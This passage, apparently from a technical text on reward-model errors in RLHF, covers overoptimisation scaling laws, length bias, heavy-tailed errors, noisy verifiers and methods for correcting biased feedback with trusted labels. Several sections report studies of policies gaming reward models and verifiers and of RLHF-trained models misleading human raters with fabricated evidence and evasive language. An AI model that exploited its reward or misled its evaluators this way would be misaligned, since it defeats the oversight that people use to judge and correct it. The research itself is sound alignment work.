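Label noise causes errors in the reward model that stay fixed while the policy trains, so they act like a bias, and scoring more responses won't remove them. Unlike a bias shared by the raters, these errors shrink when the developer collects more labels and refits the reward model.

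### Errors tied to a feature

In these calculations the error was unrelated to quality, and the policy couldn't increase one without also increasing the other somewhat. The result is worse if the error depends on a feature that the policy can keep increasing, such as length.

Suppose the true quality of a response that is ℓ hundred words long is ℓ − ℓ²/8. Quality rises up to 400 words, then falls as more of the response is padding. The developer has comparisons only between responses of 100 to 300 words, and fits a reward model whose score is linear in ℓ. The average slope of the true curve over this range is 0.5. With that slope, and the constant set so that the score is correct at 200 words, the score is 0.5 + 0.5ℓ.

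| Length in words | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 800 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1,200 | −6.0 | 6.5 |

Within the range of the data, the reward model is never wrong by more than about 0.1, and a test on new responses of the same lengths would show almost no error. Yet the policy can keep raising its score by writing longer responses, and beyond 400 words the responses get worse as their scores rise. The raters made no mistakes. The error comes from the shape of the model, as it did in O'Hagan's example of the machine with friction, where the fitted efficiency depended on the range of the readings. If the raters also gave longer responses a bonus, the slope would be steeper and the problem worse.

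### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means optimising a policy past the point where a higher score goes with lower true quality. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

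The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is about ln n − 1 for large n, so this peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses, the gold score would be about 7% below the peak. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence that the form is more than a flexible curve fitted after the fact.

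The gold model always preferred the response with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random mistakes that could explain the fall in gold score. Independent normal errors can't explain it either, since they would leave the gold score rising, as in the best-of-100 table. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, for which the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens.

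Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More training data generally gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the policy larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the reference policy. The researchers warned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

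They also calculated what would happen if developers collected new labels and refitted the reward model during training. The formula for reinforcement learning predicts that refitting k times over a total distance d would add βd log k to the gold score, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. New labels help because they cover the kinds of response that the policy has started to write. But labels from people will contain the same shared biases as before. The experiment leaves this problem out because the gold model is correct by definition.

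*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and KL divergence but did not remove the overoptimisation, so length can't have been its only cause.

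Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified model where the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they proved that

gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed, and p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt. Setting K well above the logarithm risks overoptimisation without raising the limit. More data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

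They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In one version, they generated the labels with the Bradley–Terry rule instead of always preferring the better response. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, which then stayed fixed during training. The peak gain still grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, although the fit was slightly looser. This supports the calculation for frozen label noise, in which more labels reduce the harm. The noise was mild in that the Bradley–Terry rule mostly changes the labels of responses nearly equal in quality.

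### Rare but very large errors

The best-of-100 calculation assumed a normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme more often. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

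Suppose the probability that the reward model's error exceeds t is 1/t², for t above 1. One in a million of the reference policy's responses then has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 2,000. A policy could behave like the reference policy 99% of the time and give one of these responses the other 1% of the time. Its average score would rise by about 20 points, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.08. If it instead gave a response with an error above a million once in every 100,000 responses, its score would rise by the same amount with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 20 points would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

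If the errors are independent of quality, the responses with huge errors are of average quality, so a policy that favours them raises its score without improving quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies obtain arbitrarily high scores in this way while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. They also prove that if errors and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

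To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, a small gain for that much divergence.

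This makes the heavy-tailed problem seem unlikely for those two models, though light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. The reassuring theorem also assumes that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. In the length example, the policy ended up with terrible responses even though no single error was extreme.

### Ensembles that share their errors

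If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should leave the policy with fewer errors to exploit. The formula for correlated raters shows how much this can help. In the best-of-100 example, replacing the single reward model with the average of five raises the quality of the chosen response from 1.8 to 2.3 if the models' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the quality rises only to 2.0, and if they are identical it stays at 1.8.

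Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles on real preference data. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, differing only in random seed, and then trained each version as a reward model five times with different seeds. Test accuracy was a poor guide to how the reward models would behave under selection. All 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

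The ensembles picked better summaries than a single reward model did. The summaries that a single model picked as the best of 64 beat the reference policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and to 90% for an ensemble whose members came from five different pretraining runs.

But the researchers also found five habits that the ensembles did not prevent, because every model in an ensemble rewarded them. A policy trained to be helpful began writing about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so there was less in them that could be wrong.

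Under the formula for the best policy, a small reward bonus is enough to cause such a change. Raising the share of lists from 8% to 50% means multiplying the odds of a list by 11.5. With a penalty weight τ of 0.1, this takes a bonus of 0.24 points. By the Bradley–Terry rule, a bonus of that size means the list is chosen in 56% of otherwise equal comparisons. In the real data, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models probably acquired the bonus indirectly, either from a feature correlated with lists or by extrapolating beyond the data.

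Changing the random seed also can't remove errors that come from the labels, because every member of the ensemble learns from the same labels. Evaluation has the same problem when the evaluator is trained on those labels. Eisenstein and colleagues measured their results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and with PaLM 2, which had not seen those preferences. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more cases in which further training made the responses worse.

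### Training that misleads the raters

Developers can often catch overoptimisation by reading a few responses, since a summary that has doubled in length is easy to spot. This check fails if the policy exploits a weakness that the reward model learned from people, because the people reading the responses share it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote programs. The researchers trained models with PPO, using two different reward models for the question-answering task. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated how people checked code in a pilot study. Then 35 people judged the answers, with up to three minutes for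 each, and 10 students judged the programs, with up to ten minutes for each.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

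Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The successful run with true correctness doesn't resolve the doubt, because it wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only the imitation rewards. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute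 that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, only that this study demonstrated it. The study's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for user satisfaction, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language the study measured also became more common. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These findings support the idea that approval can rise while honesty falls, but they concern style more than correctness, so they don't replace the test that Wen and colleagues attempted.

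### Noisy verifiers

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier can still accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative), perhaps because the answer is written as 1/2 and the key has 0.5.

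Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat these mistakes as random, with a false-positive rate ρ₀ and a false-negative rate ρ₁. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₀. The advantage of being correct is therefore

1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.3, the advantage is 0.6 instead of 1. Learning is slower, but correct answers still earn more. Subtracting ρ₀ from every reward and dividing by 0.6 would restore the right averages, much like the correction for label flips with a known rate. Cai and colleagues tested two corrections with artificial and real verifier errors, and both improved the trained models' reasoning. They also used an "appeals" mechanism to estimate the false-negative rate during training.

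False positives and false negatives do equal harm in this formula, but not when the verifier makes the same mistake on every answer of a particular kind. Suppose the verifier accepts any wrong answer in one unusual format, and 2% of the policy's wrong answers initially have that format. The false-positive rate is then only 2%, but a policy that always used the format would receive full reward without getting anything right. If the verifier instead rejects correct answers written as fractions, the policy can learn to write decimals and lose no reward.

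False negatives can still do serious harm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. If the verifier rejects every correct answer to a hard question, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

Experiments have found that both false positives and false negatives can harm training. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which used vision-language models to reward agents for following instructions, found that false positives reduced the final training score more than false negatives did. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier noise, cites one study in which reducing false negatives improved training and another in which language models learned to game their verifiers. These results don't establish which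 error is worse in general. A low error rate measured before training is only weak evidence that false positives will stay rare, because training can make the exploitable ones more common.

### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained language models with random or wrong rewards. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), models such as Qwen2.5-Math still became substantially more accurate. These gains seem to suggest that the accuracy of the reward hardly matters.

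*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. The random one gives each answer a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. The inverted one rewards only wrong answers. The third rewards answers that match a wrong answer reached in most of the model's attempts.

The random reward consists entirely of fresh noise, so it contains no information about which answers are correct. Because GRPO subtracts the group average, the expected advantage of every answer is zero. Any improvement must therefore come from something else in the model or the training procedure, and researchers disagree about what.

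One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that training with false rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and proposes which network layers are involved.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points instead to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Once a token's probability has risen beyond the limit, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further, but not those that would lower it. With random rewards, the two kinds of update are equally common, so clipping pushes the probability back down on average. Noise with an average of zero can thus produce a change that isn't zero on average, as it did when we squared noisy readings before averaging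 them. The study finds that this mainly changes the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability over different tokens. According to the paper, contamination is unlikely to explain the results, because the study's training data probably did not overlap with the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math.

The two explanations could both be right for different models and datasets. Neither implies that a policy can learn mathematics from random rewards, but both affect how to interpret experiments on noisy rewards. If a model improves with 40% of its rewards wrong, researchers need a comparison run with completely random rewards to tell how much of the improvement came from the correct ones.

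## How can biased feedback be corrected when some trusted labels exist?

A developer who suspects that raters or an AI judge share a bias can pay for a smaller set of better judgements, for example from experts with time to check the facts. These trusted labels are the reference for correcting the rest, like anchor observations in weather forecasting. Because trusted labels are expensive, it helps to find out first where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

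### Measuring what a reward model rewards

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) introduced three measures for this purpose and applied them to a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons and two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both models had trained on three other datasets, and one had also trained on Anthropic's. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive tone, which a reward model might learn to reward by accident.

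The first measure, feature imprint, is the number of points that a feature adds to the score when the other features are equal. It is the coefficient β in a regression:

score = constant for the comparison + β₁ × (feature 1) + β₂ × (feature 2) + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. The constant absorbs whatever the two texts in a comparison share, mainly the prompt. Training on Anthropic's data raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The model thus learned what its developers intended, but it still rewarded eloquence.

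Alignment resistance is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the answer humans rejected above the one they chose. It was 43% before training on Anthropic's data and 26% afterwards. In 8% of the comparisons, the model scored the chosen answer higher before training but not afterwards.

Resistance differs from the reward model's error rate because some of the human labels are probably wrong. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers as equal in 73% of comparisons. In the rest, it agreed with the human label in 86% of cases where both reward models also agreed with it, but in only 34% of cases where both disagreed with it. Either many of the labels in the second group were wrong, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models share a bias. Agreement of 74% is also close to the rate at which OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another.

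The third measure, robustness, shows how the reward model responds to rewording. Revel and colleagues used the language model Mistral 7B to change the tone of a random 1% of the comparisons while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive a text sounded had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds of the reward model switching to the wrong answer rose by 13%, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 11%.

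### Changing one feature at a time

A regression can separate the effects of only the features it includes. If eloquent answers also tend to be more accurate, and the regression leaves out accuracy, the coefficient for eloquence will include some of the effect of accuracy. To avoid this, the developer can test a single feature by rewriting many answers to change only that feature, scoring both versions of each, and averaging the differences.

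The rewriting can introduce other changes, such as better grammar. Suppose a plain answer scores 1.0, and a language model rewrites it as a list that scores 1.7. If the developer has the same model turn the list back into plain paragraphs and that version scores 1.3, then 0.3 of the increase came from the rewriting and 0.4 from the list format. This works if the model's other changes raise the scores of both rewritten versions equally.

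Even a clean result of 0.4 points may not all be bias, because the list may be easier to read. Trusted raters can settle this by comparing the same two versions. If they choose the list 52% of the time, its real advantage under the Bradley–Terry rule is ln(52/48), or 0.08 points, and the other 0.32 points are bias.

### Where the reward model and the policy disagree

Both methods require someone to suspect a particular feature. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for answers on which the reward model and the policy disagree. Under the usual training objective, the best policy gives higher-scoring answers more probability, other things being equal. An answer with a high score but a very low probability under the policy therefore suggests that one of the two models fails to account for something.

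The method samples several answers to each prompt and calculates the conflict for each one:

conflict = |standardised score − standardised log-probability|

Standardising a value means subtracting the average for that prompt's answers and dividing by their standard deviation. If an answer's score is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 0.5 standard deviations below, its conflict is 2. A second measure compares how the two models rank the answers. It is the number of pairs of answers that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so 10 agreements and 18 disagreements give −0.29.

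People label the prompts that have a low ranking score and a high average conflict. The developer then refits the reward model with the new labels and trains the policy again. Liu and colleagues tested this on small models, with GPT-4o or a stronger reward model in place of people. They deliberately trained the original reward model on incomplete data. The table shows average scores from a stronger reward model when GPT-4o supplied the labels and the conflict threshold was highest.

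| Reward model used for training | Safety task (lower is safer) | Helpfulness task (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Refitted with randomly chosen answers | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| Refitted with high-conflict answers | −3.53 | 3.31 |

The last two rows used equal numbers of labels, so choosing answers by conflict clearly helped. However, smaller random samples also gave better results than larger ones in both tasks. Sample size must have affected training in some way unrelated to conflict, which makes the exact gains hard to interpret.

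The method assumes that answers are safe when the two models agree. If the policy and the reward model have both learned to flatter users, the method will detect no conflict, just as a thermometer and a background that are both 2° too warm produce an innovation of zero.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Once a developer has trusted labels, the simplest use for them is to correct an average. Suppose an AI judge marks answers as correct or incorrect, and the developer wants to know the share π that is really correct. The judge passes 90% of correct answers, its true-positive rate, and 30% of incorrect ones, its false-positive rate. The share that it passes is then

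observed = 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (observed − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the judge passes 66% of the answers, the true share is (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6, or 0.60.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.6 magnifies the random error in the observed share by 1.67, and the two rates have errors of their own because the developer has to estimate them from trusted labels. Writing V for the variance of each estimate,

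V(π) ≈ [V(observed) + (1 − π)² V(false-positive rate) + π² V(true-positive rate)] / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)²

With 10,000 judged answers, the standard error of the observed share is 0.005. If the developer estimates the rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the standard error of the corrected share is 0.044. With half as many trusted labels it would be 0.061, about as large as the error of 0.06 that the correction removes. A judge with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 would be almost useless, because the correction divides by the difference between them, 0.1, which multiplies every error by ten.

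The judge's pass rates must also hold for the new answers. Suppose training makes the policy's wrong answers more persuasive, so the judge passes 50% of them instead of 30%. It still passes 90% of correct answers, and the share of correct answers stays at 60%. The judge will then pass 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 74%, of all answers. With the old rates, the formula estimates that 73% of answers are correct, so the developer will see an improvement of 13 percentage points even though accuracy has not changed.

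### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct an average. It uses a large set of answers marked only by the judge, and a small set marked by both the judge and people:

estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (human mark − judge's mark) on the small set

In the example, the judge's pass rate is 6 percentage points too high. The human-minus-judge difference therefore averages −0.06, and the corrected estimate is 0.66 − 0.06, or 0.60. The developer doesn't need to know which answers the judge gets wrong. If the small set is a random sample of the same kind of answers as the large one, the judge's bias is the same on average in both, so it cancels.

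For n answers in the small set and N in the large one, the variance of the estimate is

V(human − judge)/n + V(judge)/N

V is the variance across individual answers. The judge disagrees with people on 18% of answers, so V(human − judge) is about 0.18 − 0.06², or 0.176. The table compares the methods for 10,000 answers marked by the judge.

| Method | Trusted labels | Average estimate | Standard error |
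|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None | 0.66 | 0.005 |
| Judge corrected with its error rates | 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers | 0.60 | 0.044 |
| Human marks alone | 200 random answers | 0.60 | 0.035 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 200 random answers | 0.60 | 0.030 |

With this judge, 200 human marks on the new answers are more useful on their own than 200 labels used to estimate the judge's error rates. The error-rate method is therefore most useful when a developer can reuse the same rates for many sets of answers. Prediction-powered inference does slightly better than human marks alone, making 200 marks as useful as about 265.

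A more accurate judge helps much more. If it passed 98% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, the same 200 labels would be as informative as about 1,300. But if the judge disagreed with people on more than about a quarter of answers, using its marks would make the estimate noisier than using the human marks alone. Statisticians can limit this noise by multiplying the judge's marks by a weight below 1 in both parts of the formula.

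Prediction-powered inference in this form corrects only the average. If the judge overrates long answers, the average becomes right but each long answer's score is still too high, and a policy trained on those scores will write answers that are too long.

### Correcting the labels used for training

Correcting individual labels requires an error rate for each kind of answer. In the earlier length example, 38% of careful raters would choose the longer response, but a length bonus raised this to 57%. The effect is the same as switching about 32% of the choices for the shorter response to the longer one. With that error rate, the pass-rate formula recovers the original 38%, since (0.574 − 0.316)/(1 − 0.316) ≈ 0.38. A single error rate for the whole dataset would not work, because it would also adjust pairs of equal length, which need no correction.

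In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate such rates from a small trusted set. They consider feedback on single responses, such as a like (1) or a dislike (0), rather than comparisons. For a response x, μ(x) is the probability that a true 1 is recorded as a 0, and ν(x) is the probability that a true 0 is recorded as a 1. Their method has two stages.

In the first stage, a small neural network predicts μ and ν for every response. The method then converts each recorded label into an estimate of the true one:

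estimated label = (recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. These values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they average to the true label. The average for a response with a true label of 1 is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, which is 1, and the average for one with a true label of 0 is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5, which is 0.

To check the predicted rates, the method matches the noisy examples with the trusted ones by optimal transport, a technique for turning one set of points into another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching two examples is larger if their responses or labels differ. Training adjusts μ and ν to reduce the total penalty, so that the estimated labels resemble the trusted labels of similar responses.

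The second stage trains the reward model with a corrected loss. Let L₁ be the ordinary loss if the label is 1 and L₀ the loss if it is 0. Then

loss for a recorded 1 = [(1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

loss for a recorded 0 = [(1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

This is the correction for random flips, with rates that vary between responses. Pan and colleagues prove that it gives the same loss on average as clean labels if the rates are correct and μ + ν is below 1 everywhere. Their proof that the method can find the correct rates makes a stronger assumption, that every noisy response has similar responses in the trusted data, some with a true label of 1 and some with 0.

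They tested the method on three datasets, treating the original labels as the truth. They kept 5% as trusted labels (roughly 1,800 for HelpSteer) and flipped some of the rest with probabilities that depended on the response. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained. A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

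| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competitor without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best competitor with trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Much of the gain comes from letting the error rate vary between responses. Having trusted labels made little difference among the competing methods, since the best one without them did almost as well as the best one with them. CleanRM had the highest R² throughout, but several competitors had a lower average absolute error on each dataset. Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models, and it scored 0.79 on the safety benchmark HarmBench with CleanRM, compared with 0.67 without correction.

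Using more than about 60% of the trusted set did not further improve performance on UltraFeedback. But the trusted examples came from the same data as the noisy ones, so both covered the same kinds of response. A developer whose experts label only short factual answers would not have this advantage.

### Predicting errors from the comparison

It is also possible to model errors that vary between comparisons without any trusted labels, by making stronger assumptions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do this for DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. If p is the probability that the policy's implied scores give to the recorded choice, and ε is the probability of a flip, the loss for one comparison is

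−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

A logistic regression predicts ε from six quantities: the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implied scores. Training first fits the flip model for a while, then alternates between updating the policy and updating the flip model.

The flip probability ε changes how strongly a comparison affects the policy. In ordinary DPO, a recorded choice with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.8. The weight falls to 0.17 at ε = 0.3 and to zero at ε = 0.5. Above 0.5 it is negative, so training moves the policy towards the opposite choice.

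Xu and colleagues tested the method on comparisons from UltraFeedback with simulated flips. The table shows how often a policy trained from Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked clean test pairs correctly. The fixed-rate method is the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Fixed-rate correction | Flip probability varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
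| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Accuracy hardly fell with 40% of the labels wrong, but the simulation made the errors unusually predictable. A logistic model using the same kind of features as the method scored each comparison, and every label with a score above a threshold was flipped. In a harder test, the method used only the length features. With the original labels, the policy's answers beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, against 67.0% for ordinary DPO, so the method did not improve the answers in that case.

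Another limitation is that the features include the size of the length difference but not which answer is longer, so they can describe raters who make more mistakes on long texts but not raters who favour them. The model would have to put a length preference into the scores. A more basic problem is that replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the loss unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether most labels are right or wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges to the right parameters, but only if the policy's preference probabilities are already correct.

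### Fitting the reward and the bias together

When the developer can name a bias, trusted labels can help separate it from the true reward. For a bias toward length, the developer can model ordinary raters' choices with the earlier formula, which adds β points per unit of length, and trusted raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry rule alone. Both models use the same true reward r, so fitting them together estimates both r and β. The developer then trains the policy on r alone.

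For example, suppose one response is one unit longer than another. Ordinary raters choose the longer response 57% of the time, which implies a score difference of +0.3, and trusted raters choose it 38% of the time, which implies −0.5. The length bonus β is the difference between these scores, 0.8. With 10,000 ordinary choices and 100 trusted ones, the standard error of β is about 0.2, almost all of it from the trusted choices. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would require about 2,000 trusted choices.

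This has the same structure as variational bias correction, which estimates bias coefficients alongside the state of the atmosphere. The reward corresponds to the temperature, and length corresponds to a predictor such as the thickness of a layer of air. Both methods can correct only the biases that someone has included in the formula.

Without trusted labels, the split between reward and bias depends on the developer's assumptions, as the split between temperature and instrument bias depended on the assumed variances. Suppose length adds 0.8 points in the ordinary choices, and the fit divides this between length's true value and bias, penalising the square of each part equally. The total penalty is smallest when each part is 0.4, whatever the true split is. Forecasters also have a background from a physical model and other instruments that measure the same air, but a reward model has no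 comparable forecast of what a good answer should score.

Some of the trusted comparisons must also pair answers of different lengths. If both answers in every trusted pair are equally long, the comparisons contain no information about the value of length, so collecting more such pairs would not help to estimate β.

### When the reference is wrong

Errors in the trusted labels pass into the result of all these corrections. If the trusted labelers mark a tenth of incorrect answers as correct, prediction-powered inference will give 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.64 in the earlier example, instead of 0.60. More labels from the same people would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

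The risk is greater when the reference is another set of models. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's dataset with the preferences of eight highly rated reward models. For 7% of the labels, no model's preference matched, and for another 19%, only one to three did. To see why, three annotators examined 40 examples from each of four levels of agreement. Among the labels that no model matched and the annotators also disagreed with, 64% were clear human mistakes.

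The researchers then designed source-aware cleaning, which flips the labels that no model supports. In the harmlessness data, where both answers were often bad, it also removes comparisons whose labels have little support. It keeps the other disagreements, which often reflect differences in taste. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data.

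Unanimity is strong evidence only if the models' errors are independent. If each of eight models is wrong 20% of the time independently, all of them will be wrong on the same comparison about once in 390,000. If they share a bias, unanimous errors may be far more common. Suppose human labels are wrong in 10% of comparisons, and the committee unanimously corrects half of those but is also unanimously wrong on 2% of the comparisons that people got right. The method then fixes 5% of all labels and makes 1.8% wrong, so about a quarter of its changes introduce errors, which would all be in the direction of the shared bias.

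The evaluation can't rule this out, because GPT-4o may share biases with the committee. Yeh and colleagues also report that test accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own dataset's test set. Cleaning makes the labels agree more with the committee, so they are easier to predict even where the committee is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their reward models may differ from true human preferences, and the only direct comparison with people is the annotators' checks on 160 examples.

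*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. It used a committee of six reward models and scored the trained policies with a separate reward model.

| Treatment of labels | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Flip if all six models disagree | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
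| Remove if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Flip if most disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if most disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

Flipping labels helped only on Anthropic's data, which the earlier method was designed for. Removing labels that most of the committee rejected gave the best result on all four datasets. Removal is safer in principle, because removing a correct label only loses data, while flipping it adds an error. But this doesn't explain why, on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six models rejected was almost as harmful as flipping them.

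Ordinary preference data can be a weak reference in the same way. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a reward model one attribute at a time. It uses 53,678 public comparisons to find the direction of each edit and 13,172 others to choose its size. If those comparisons contain the bias the developer wants to remove, they are a poor guide to how much of it to remove.

### How many trusted labels, and on which answers?

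A few hundred labels on randomly chosen answers can correct an average, but they may give little information about a rare bias. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers have an unusual format in which the judge makes many mistakes. A random sample of 200 answers will contain about four of these. Measuring the judge's error rate for that format to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 labels, and collecting those by random sampling would mean labelling about 5,000 answers.

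It is cheaper to choose answers of that kind deliberately, for example because a single-feature test or a high conflict score has pointed to them. The developer then has to weight the results. With 100 labels from the unusual format and 100 from the rest, the overall correction is

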